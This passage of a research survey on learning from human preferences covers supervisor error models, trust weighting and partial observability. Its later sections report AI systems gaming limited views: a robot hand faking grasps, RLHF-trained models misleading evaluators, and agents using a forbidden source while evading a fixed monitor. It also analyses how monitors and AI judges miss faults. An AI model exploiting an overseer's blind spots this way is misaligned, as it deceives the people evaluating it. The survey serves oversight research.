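The learner doesn't know $\delta$, so it assumes that every value between 0 and a maximum $M$ is equally likely. Averaging over these values gives the predicted chance of a correct answer for a difference $z$ between 0 and $M$:

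$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{z}\right).$$

A high $M$ describes a supervisor who may misjudge even large differences. The choice of $M$ determines how much the learner takes from each answer. Suppose it is weighing two equally likely hypotheses, one in which the new drive is better by 0.1 and one in which it is worse by 0.1:

| $M$ | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Odds after one answer |
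|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 7.6 to 1 |

With $M = 1$, the learner needs three matching answers to become as confident as it does after one answer with $M = 0.25$.

The learner also assumes a new $\delta$ for each answer. With a single fixed $\delta$, one unusually large mistake could prevent it from ever finding the right weights. Letting $\delta$ vary slows learning but suits a supervisor who changes their mind, or several supervisors who take turns. Setting $M$ too low is still dangerous, because the model treats mistakes about differences larger than $M$ as impossible. If $M$ is 0.25 and the supervisor misjudges a difference of 0.3, the learner gives the true weights a probability of zero and cannot recover them.

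To save computation, the learner ignores mistakes when it searches for the next policy to show. It chooses policies by their expected utility of selection, as *APRIL* did. Akrour and colleagues prove that ignoring mistakes overstates this quantity by at most about $M/20$. The overstatement is largest when the two policies differ in utility by about $0.28M$, which is enough to matter but which, under the model, the supervisor misjudges 18% of the time.

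### What happens when the learner underrates its supervisor

In the main experiment, the learner had to reach a target square in a grid of 25 squares, where half of its moves failed. A program acted as the supervisor and made mistakes according to the ridge model. The researchers set the program's true $M$ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and gave the learner an assumed $M$ that was either correct or too high.

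The program's true reliability had the largest effect on how fast the learner improved, but the learner's assumption about that reliability affected how many mistakes the program made. With its true reliability fixed at $M = 0.25$, the program made more mistakes when the learner assumed 1 than when it assumed 0.25. A learner that assumes too high an $M$ changes its estimates slowly, so it keeps showing poor trajectories, which are hard to tell apart. A learner that assumes the correct $M$ soon shows better trajectories, which are easier to compare, so the supervisor makes fewer mistakes.

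The result comes entirely from simulated supervisors, with 21 runs per setting. The effect might be stronger with people, who can get bored or annoyed by poor questions. But the experiment did not test a learner that overrates its supervisor, and overrating could be worse according to the model. The result therefore supports estimating a supervisor's reliability accurately, but does not show that more trust is always better.

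The number of answers the learner needed varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reaching a target in the 25-square grid | 30 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Riding a bicycle, low noise | 15 |
| Nao humanoid robot, reaching a target posture, 13 states | 10 |
| Nao humanoid robot, reaching a target posture, 20 states | 24 |

Akrour and colleagues attribute the learner's slow progress in the grid to how it described trajectories. It recorded the time spent on each square but not which squares were neighbours, so it could infer little about one square from an answer about the next. For the pole, the description had only nine features, one of which was centred on the balanced position, and two answers were enough at every noise level.

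Wilson and colleagues' method needed about 15 answers for the pole and 20 for the bicycle, more than *Programming by Feedback* needed. But its clips typically lasted ten steps, so 15 pairs contained about 300 steps, while one trajectory of the pole in *Programming by Feedback* lasted 3,000. The supervisor in *Programming by Feedback* therefore had much more to watch.

### A mistake on a real robot

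People gave the answers in an earlier version of the method, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search. In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. After each attempt of 80 time steps, the supervisor activated the e-puck's front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and then returned the robot to the start.

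In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers. In one run, however, the supervisor's third answer mistakenly favored an attempt in which the robot spent much less time at the target. The learner then gave its highest weight to the state in which no target was in the camera's view, and its policy got worse, but it recovered after the next answer.

The supervisors were the researchers, who knew both the task and the algorithm, but they misjudged an attempt they had just watched. The quick recovery is encouraging, but the robot had only 16 states and five actions, and one incident doesn't show how often people make such mistakes. *Interactive Robot Education* also reports the grid experiment with the same settings and findings, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the effect of underrating a supervisor.

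### Error types in simulated tests

The ridge model covers mistakes that people make because two options are similar. People also make other kinds. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated supervisors that each depart from perfect answers in one way:

| Supervisor | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step in a clip only 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
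| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time, however large the difference |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum return |
| Tying | Declares a tie if the returns are close |

The short-sighted supervisor represents someone who mainly remembers the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight. If a car tailgates for most of the clip and drops back at the end, this supervisor may still rate the drive as good.

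Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from supervisors that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly with those that answered randomly or made mistakes. On the four-legged robot, ties and skips led to better results than a perfect answer to every question. This may be because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes the reward model score them too differently.

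The log-loss helps to explain why a 10% error rate can do so much damage. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that one clip is better by 10 points, but the supervisor chooses the other by mistake. The loss is then about 10, as much as the total for 14 comparisons in which the model gives each clip a 50% chance. Training therefore shifts the model strongly towards the mistake. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss to about 3. The ridge model has no such limit, because it treats a mistake about a large enough difference as impossible.

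The learner in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) identifies what the preferred clips have in common and rewards behaviour that resembles them, instead of fitting each pair separately. Its performance remained stable with up to 20% wrong answers, while the performance of rival methods fell by up to 73% on some sets of recordings. Some of those rivals did better when there were few errors.

### How people differ from simulated supervisors

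Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that researchers often use synthetic answers because user studies are expensive and complicated. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why human answers were often less useful than a program's in their Atari experiments: people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at an uneven pace, so many of their answers covered a narrow range of situations. An uneven pace can make the answers less useful even if they are all correct.

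*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people with a program more systematically. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run from 1,000 answers, given in ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the robot received the majority's choice. The program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table gives the robot's performance as a share of what it achieved when trained on the true reward.

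| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's answers led to better behaviour than the program's at the start, when the robot moved almost at random, but to worse behaviour at the end. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to guide a learner once its behaviour is close to the target. In the grid experiment, by contrast, the simulated supervisor made fewer mistakes as the learner improved.

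The crowd must have shared a way of judging that differed from the program's, because individual mistakes cannot explain the difference. If each person independently chose the wrong clip 30% of the time, a majority of 50 people would be wrong in well under 1% of cases. People may not have been able to see small differences in reward, or may have cared about something else. The robot that learned to walk from human answers ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground, so what looked like good walking to the crowd did not match the ordinary definition.

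Training only on pairs where people largely agreed did not noticeably improve the policies, so removing controversial pairs is not a reliable way to remove errors. Metcalf and colleagues still consider synthetic answers useful for developing methods, but warn that conclusions about final performance drawn from them may not carry over to people.

### Weighing and inverting supervisors

When several people answer the questions, the learner has to combine their choices. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* puts the typical rate of disagreement between people at about 25%. Two people who want the same thing would disagree this often if each independently made mistakes about 15% of the time. The same rate could also come from people who never make mistakes but want different things in a quarter of cases. The disagreement rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

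Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, assume that everyone should be teaching the same reward and that some people are unreliable. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each supervisor $k$ along with the reward $R$:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

A supervisor whose answers usually fit the reward gets a positive value, and one who answers at random gets a value near zero. A supervisor who consistently picks the worse clip, perhaps after misreading the instructions, gets a negative value, and the learner reverses their answers. The supervisors don't need to judge the same pairs.

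A supervisor who always chooses the worse clip can be more useful than one who guesses. With 500 answers from two reliable supervisors, two who guessed and one who always chose the worse clip, a walking robot scored 533. When a third guesser replaced the supervisor who chose the worse clips, it scored 263. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 answers. A supervisor who reverses only some of their answers is less useful, and the learner gives those answers little weight.

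The formula cannot identify which supervisors are right. Reversing the reward and all the trust values leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the answers fit equally well whether most supervisors are reliable or most give reversed answers. To handle this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust and a reward of zero, which makes the first update close to a majority vote. The learner found the right direction in all 200 simulations with three reliable supervisors and one reversed, but never found it with one reliable supervisor and three reversed.

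On a robot-arm task where one of four supervisors always gave reversed answers, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, which filters out individual suspicious answers, succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE, which gives every supervisor equal weight, had a success rate near zero. The methods differed less when that supervisor answered at random instead. All the supervisors were programs, and each was reliable, random or reversed throughout. A person may be reliable about braking but careless about lane changes, and a single trust value for that person cannot represent the difference.

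The method also cannot distinguish a supervisor's errors from a difference in preference. Suppose three car owners prefer cautious driving and one prefers bold driving. If the bold owner chooses to overtake whenever the others would wait, the learner gives that owner negative trust and counts each vote for overtaking as a vote for waiting.

### Keeping different users apart

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, start from the assumption that users really do want different things. Training a separate policy for each user takes many answers per person, and someone has to check every policy for safety. For medical devices such as powered exoskeletons, this can mean a clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC, therefore divides users into a small number of groups:

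1. It trains a neural network on recordings from all users to predict how each action changes the state. This step uses none of the users' answers, so their mistakes cannot affect it.
2. It fits one reward model per group and assigns each user to the group whose model best predicts that user's answers.
3. It retrains each group's reward model mainly on the answers of its members, with a small weight for everyone else's so that very small groups still have enough data.
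4. It repeats the assignment and retraining, then trains one policy per group.

Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users who each labelled 50 or 100 single clips of a robot as "good" or "bad". For two of the four robots, users differed in how much they valued energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. The users did not make pairwise choices, but the grouping could work in a similar way for comparisons.

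With users divided into three or five groups, PREC achieved higher average satisfaction than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Satisfaction was also higher among the least satisfied 30% of users, whose wishes a shared policy is least likely to reflect. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels using the error types from *B-Pref*. Grouping similar users helps because one person's mistakes have less influence on the group's reward model.

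The designer must choose the number of groups. If there are too few, someone with an unusual preference still gets a policy made for others, and if there are too many, each group has so few answers that mistakes again have a large effect on its policy. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users, whose preferences may not divide into clear groups.

### When an error is a different preference

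Akrour and colleagues point out that their learner cannot distinguish a supervisor's competence from their consistency, because it can check only whether the supervisor's answers agree with each other, not whether they serve the supervisor's goal. It therefore treats a supervisor who always overlooks a hazard as completely reliable, and one who sensibly changes their mind after seeing better driving as error-prone.

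Asking the same question twice can reveal some mistakes. If a supervisor gives different answers to the same pair, at least one of them probably reflects inattention or a difference too small to notice. But a supervisor can also give the same wrong answer twice, for instance if the camera hides an important detail. Asking other people doesn't reliably show whether the answer is wrong either, since they may share the misperception or have different preferences.

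Whether an answer is an error also depends on what the designer wanted people to compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a van that can enter a tunnel and come out at a random exit. At one exit it hits a sheep. One van takes this gamble and is lucky, while another makes the better decision but ends up in a worse position. A supervisor who judges outcomes prefers the lucky van and one who judges decisions prefers the other, so either answer is an error if the designer wanted the other comparison.

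People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. For example, a driver who enjoys fast overtaking might choose the slower drive because they don't want every car to drive fast. A learning algorithm that models the driver's own taste would treat this answer as an error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that answers are better understood as survey responses, which depend partly on how the question is asked, than as direct observations of a fixed preference.

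### Training people to fit the model

If the form of the question affects the answers, designers can try to make people answer in the way the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game. They wanted to change how people use their preferences when comparing clips, not the preferences themselves. They argue that this would be useful even if researchers had a perfect model of how people naturally choose, because the learner might need fewer answers or have stronger guarantees if people chose differently.

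Showing people the return or regret is only a proof-of-concept intervention, because calculating either requires the true reward. Training people and rewording the question don't have this limitation.

The main objection is that better agreement with the model doesn't prove that the learner has understood the person. In the delivery game, the researchers told participants what each event was worth and could therefore check the answers against a known reward. A car owner has no such list of values. If training leads the owner to ignore a vague unease about a drive because it doesn't fit the formula, the answers become more consistent, but the learner loses information about what the owner wants. Training several supervisors the same way could also hide real differences between them. But leaving people untrained doesn't make their answers neutral, because every interface encourages some way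 of comparing.

Training can also teach supervisors the wrong way to compare. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that supervisors who assume a perfect learner often produce worse policies. Training supervisors to compare by regret encourages this assumption, so in the paper's cliff-road example, the supervisors' answers could fit the regret model very well and still put the car at risk.

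## What a comparison cannot reveal to the supervisor

Researchers used choices between short clips to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

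The people comparing these clips picked the one with the better grasp, as far as the video showed. Unlike random and short-sighted errors, which come from the supervisor, this error came from the recording, so a more careful supervisor would have chosen the same clip. Further comparisons during training can expose a reward model that relies on the wrong feature, but they don't help here because the supervisor sees the new behaviour and approves of it.

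### Why more answers don't help

Suppose two policies perform the same task. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time, and all its failures are visible in the recording. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time, but 80% of its failures look like successes.

| Share of runs | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60% | 50% |
| Failures that look like successes | 0% | 40% |
| Visible failures | 40% | 10% |
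| Apparent successes | 60% | 90% |

Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of its runs and policy B in 50%. Recordings show all of A's failures, but B visibly fails in only 10% of its runs. The supervisor watches one recording of each policy and picks one only if it looks better. The supervisor picks A when A succeeds and B visibly fails, which happens in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of pairs. The supervisor picks B when A fails and B does not visibly fail, which happens in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs, six times as often. If the recordings showed every failure, the supervisor would pick A in 30% of pairs and B in 20%.

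More answers only increase the learner's confidence. Suppose the learner starts from even odds and assumes that the better policy wins 60% of the decided pairs. Each win for B multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each win for A divides them by 1.5. After seven decided pairs, with the expected six wins for B, the odds are 7.6 to 1. After 28 pairs at the same rate, they are more than 3,000 to 1. Asking fifty supervisors instead of one makes no difference, because they all watch the same recordings.

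The choices also reduce what the learner gains from real improvement. If B keeps hiding four-fifths of its failures, an increase in its real success rate from 50% to 60% raises its apparent rate only from 90% to 92%. Hiding all its failures would raise the apparent rate to 100%.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem formally. The supervisor sees only an observation $o$ of each trajectory, such as a video or a log. From it they form a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each trajectory $\xi$ that might lie behind the observation. They then compare the returns they expect under this belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry errors. A learner that assumes the supervisor saw everything ends up fitting, up to a constant, the apparent return

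$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o_\xi)\, G(\xi'),$$

where $o_\xi$ is what the supervisor sees of trajectory $\xi$ and $G$ is the true return.

Let $J$ be a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return. The supervisor overestimates some trajectories and underestimates others. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

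$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The policy looks better, and the supervisor overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. The supervisor underestimates the policy less, but it really does worse.

Neither definition requires intent. Policy B shows deceptive inflation relative to A, because the supervisor overestimates its success rate by 40 points.

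The main theorem covers deterministic observations. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures relative to the truly best one. Its apparent return is higher and its true return is lower than the truly best policy's, so its difference $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. That requires a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$ or both.

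Overjustification is the less obvious failure. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software while the supervisor reads only the log. A quiet installation leaves the log empty if it succeeds and prints an error if it fails. Skipping the installation also leaves the log empty. A verbose installation documents its success, but the supervisor dislikes the long log. Suppose a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 4 and everything else 0, and that installations succeed half the time. The apparent value then depends on how often the supervisor takes an empty log for a success:

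| Action | True value | Apparent value, trusting supervisor (90%) | Apparent value, sceptical supervisor (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Installing quietly is the best action, but it never looks best to the supervisor. The trusting supervisor teaches the learner to skip the installation, and the sceptical one teaches it to produce long logs. With these values, an intermediate level of trust doesn't help, because skipping looks best above 40% trust and verbose installation looks best below it. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of this example, the learner switched between the two bad policies at close to the level of trust the theory predicted.

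The apparent and true returns would agree if the supervisor knew exactly which policy produced the recording and reasoned perfectly about it. A supervisor who knew policy B this well would give each apparent success only a 50/90 (56%) probability of being real, but would have little need to watch the recordings.

### Modelling what the supervisor believes

The learner wrongly assumes that the supervisor saw everything. If it knew the supervisor's beliefs, it could correct for them, though not always completely. Suppose two successful installations leave the same log, but one ran with error messages switched off. The supervisor considers both equally likely and values the log at 5 points. The true values could be 5 points each, or 0 for the installation with error messages on and 10 for the one with them off. The learner cannot tell which is right from any number of comparisons, because the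 supervisor's choices depend only on the average. If it settles on 0 and 10, it will switch off error messages.

In general, adding $G'$ to the true return leaves every choice probability unchanged if the supervisor's beliefs average it to zero for every observation:

$$\sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G'(\xi) = 0 \quad \text{for all } o.$$

Some of these changes are impossible, because a return must be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the changes that remain possible. In the verbose log example, no ambiguity remains, so unlimited answers would determine the return up to a constant.

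The researchers tested the correction in four simulated cases, giving the learner the supervisor's exact beliefs and choice probabilities. The corrected method found the best policy in three cases, and the standard method found it in none. Ambiguity remained in the case where the corrected method failed and in one where it succeeded, a success the researchers attribute to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Real supervisors are harder to model, since nobody forms a probability for every possible trajectory.

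*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs by features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. As in *APRIL*, the value of a recording is a weighted sum of features, but here the features are those the supervisor believes the recording shows. If the learner accounts for the supervisor having mistaken the hand in front of the ball for a grasp, it attributes the approval to grasping and not to blocking the camera.

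The ambiguity disappears if the supervisor's beliefs vary enough to separate the features that can occur. But a supervisor who believes that every ball the hand holds is also undamaged reveals only the combined value of "held" and "undamaged", so the learner cannot tell how bad it would be to crush the ball.

The learner can do without the supervisor's exact list of features if it has a set from which a linear formula recovers them in a way that fits the supervisor's beliefs, and if this larger model also leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it.

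### A monitor that reads the whole record

Another remedy leaves the supervisor's view as it is and adds a second evaluator with a better one. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three language models take part in training:

1. The learner performs a task with software tools and receives a reward based on what an ordinary evaluator would see.
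2. A monitor reads the whole trajectory and either describes a deception, citing evidence, or reports that it found none.
3. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claim. A correct accusation scores $+c$, a correct report of no deception scores 0, and anything else scores $-c$.

The monitor is trained to maximise this score, and the learner loses $\lambda$ times the score whenever the verifier confirms a deception. With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a monitor that found all of policy B's hidden failures would cut B's payoff from 0.9 to 0.5, below A's 0.6. A monitor that found only half of them would leave B with 0.7, so B would still beat A unless the penalty were larger.

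Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the learner and the monitor both behave honestly at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and that the penalty outweighs anything a dishonest policy gains from the evaluator's limited view. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its expected score for any claim is off by less than $c/2$ and the penalty is large enough to allow for these errors. Without errors, correct claims score at least $c$ more than incorrect ones, so errors this small cannot reverse their order.

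The experiments gave the learner ways to cheat, such as a forbidden source of correct answers in a search task. These are the results for the largest learner, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Reward only | Untrained monitor | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive replies | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| Search: used the forbidden source | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Search: success without it | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.4% |
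| Shopping: success without restricted tools | 0.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

Training the monitor made a large difference in role-play and a moderate one in search. In shopping, the difference was smaller than the reported uncertainty. With another kind of monitor that stayed fixed, deception first declined and then rose sharply, because the learner learned to use wording that the monitor didn't detect. A weaker monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well as the larger one.

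The evidence that the verifier met the theorem's condition is weaker. The reported error estimates range from $0.18c$ to $0.49c$, depending on the model. Each is twice the larger of two rates, the share of valid claims the verifier rejects and the share of false claims it accepts. These rates are averages over many claims, but the condition limits the error for every possible trajectory and claim, including the rare ones that a learner would seek out. Another AI model decided which role-play replies were deceptive, although it agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples. The monitor can use only what is in the record, so if a real robot's camera is the only sensor, the monitor sees the same apparent grasp as the supervisor.

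### People who approved more wrong answers

Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that training on human approval can make people's judgements less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They further trained two small language models with a reward meant to imitate human judgement, and compared how people evaluated the models' output before and after this training.

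Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long story was right. They could consult the story, and the model argued for its answer. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers one at a time rather than in pairs, although one of the reward models was trained on pairwise choices between chatbot responses.

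| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general chatbot reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Change in overall approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes for the stories and slightly more time than before for the programs. After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

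In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the result after examining the code. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the stories. The reward could therefore only favour answers that sounded right, and the learner could hardly learn to answer correctly.

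Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they brought back the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning may therefore account for part of the difference. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. In the programming version, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

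The human evaluators did approve more wrong answers from these particular models. But the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens when the learner and the reward model have the information they need. It is closer to a test of what happens when the judge cannot see the evidence, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analyse. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and note that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. Li and colleagues' search task is a more recent example, though it had no human evaluators. Training on the visible outcome alone raised use of the forbidden source to about 100% in all three models, which sometimes presented what they found there as the result of an ordinary search.

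### From two-second clips to sixteen-hour tasks

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments compared clips of one to two seconds, in which little could happen out of sight. AI agents, language models that use software tools over many steps, now do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR cautions that it cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current tasks.

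The figure refers to human working time, and an agent's record may take less time to read. But if a supervisor needed only a tenth of the working time to read each record, 700 comparisons of two records would take 2,240 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues' contractors gave 700 answers in about 47 minutes.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how long people take to check medium-length records. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks, such as editing a design, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The 850 recordings average about 12 minutes, but reviewers spent 15 minutes per recording checking it against the other instruction in its pair, which it should not satisfy. Reviewers also had difficulty checking recordings against the instructions the annotators had followed. For 327 of the 850,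 they could not resolve their doubts about whether the task was complete, even though the annotator had set out to complete it.

Long tasks also make a single choice less informative. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that people must combine several judgements into one overall preference, which is hard to do and ambiguous to learn from. For example, one record may show better work and the other a more careful procedure.

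### What AI judges miss

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge these records. Studies of these AI judges do not test human supervisors, but they can show which errors cannot be detected from a given view of the record.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with 100 correct runs and 300 copies that each contained one deliberate fault. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged.

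A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of these four types. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs equally often, because the text it received was identical. The share of faults flagged, taken alone, therefore overstates what a judge can detect. A supervisor choosing between two such runs by their replies could only guess.

When the same model read the whole record and checked each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It did worse when it saw the steps but had to judge only the reply. However, the step-checking judge flagged only 18% of the 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty. The study covers only two models and faults that the researcher inserted, so these rates may not apply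 elsewhere.

The recordings in *AgentHorizon* are longer, with a median of 121 steps. In one, someone drew a pentagon where the instruction called for a triangle, then coloured and exported the design correctly. GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record was the best judge on the 528 hardest items. It accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones, an average of 80.9%. Without the tools, its average was 68.6%. The same kind of tools lowered another model's average, that of Qwen 3.6 27B, from 77.6% to 70.4%.

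A judge with these error rates could still rank policies correctly if its errors affected all of them equally. It would then accept about 47% of policy A's runs and 41% of policy B's. But B would rank above A if the judge accepted more than about 22% of B's failures and still only 10% of A's. Training makes this more likely because it reinforces whichever failures the judge accepts. The *AgentHorizon* recordings do not test for this, since people made them while following a different instruction and were not trying to deceive a judge.

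### Giving the supervisor a better view

A fuller recording is the most direct remedy, and adding white lines was enough for the robot hand. But a partial improvement may not change which policy the supervisor prefers. If a second camera exposed half of policy B's hidden failures, B would still look successful 70% of the time and beat A. B stops winning only when less than a fifth of its failures are hidden. More footage also takes longer to watch, and a learner can still gain from whatever remains out of view.

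Lang and colleagues mention combining a few laborious full inspections with many quick partial ones. If the learner pooled the answers about A and B, more than three-quarters of the pairs would need a full inspection before A came out ahead. The learner could instead use the inspections to estimate how far to trust appearances. If the supervisor fully inspected 50 apparent successes of policy B, about 28 would turn out to be real, which is enough to reveal the problem. The learner would have to update this estimate as the policy changed.

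Software can check some outcomes automatically, such as whether a program passes a set of tests or a refund reached the right account. These checks don't depend on what the supervisor sees, but they cover only what someone thought to test. In Wen and colleagues' study, the faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In Mohammadi's study, 175 of the 300 faults left the refund or referral correct, so a check of the final result would have missed them. Lù and colleagues add that scripts are hard to write for tasks with many acceptable results, such as designing a logo.

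An AI assistant could read the record and point the supervisor to suspicious passages, much as Li and colleagues' monitor does for the verifier. Requiring the assistant to quote the record helps prevent invented accusations. In Li and colleagues' search task, removing the automatic check that quoted passages appeared in the record made the verifier accept about half of the false claims, and the learner went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. These experiments do not measure whether people choose better with such help. An assistant could also miss the same things as the supervisor, or persuade them of something false. Asking the learner what happened would avoid some of these problems, but nobody has a reliable way to make it report all the information it has.

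The supervisor can also compare steps instead of whole records. An action query about the installation would offer a choice between a command that suppresses error messages and one that doesn't, so a supervisor who understands the commands would see the concealment before it happened. At four seconds per question, asking about 121 steps would take about eight minutes. But the supervisor needs to know the correct procedure, including any missing steps, such as the eligibility check before a refund. Some failures also build up from steps that look harmless. For example, each of the robot hand's small movements towards the camera's line of sight could have looked fine.
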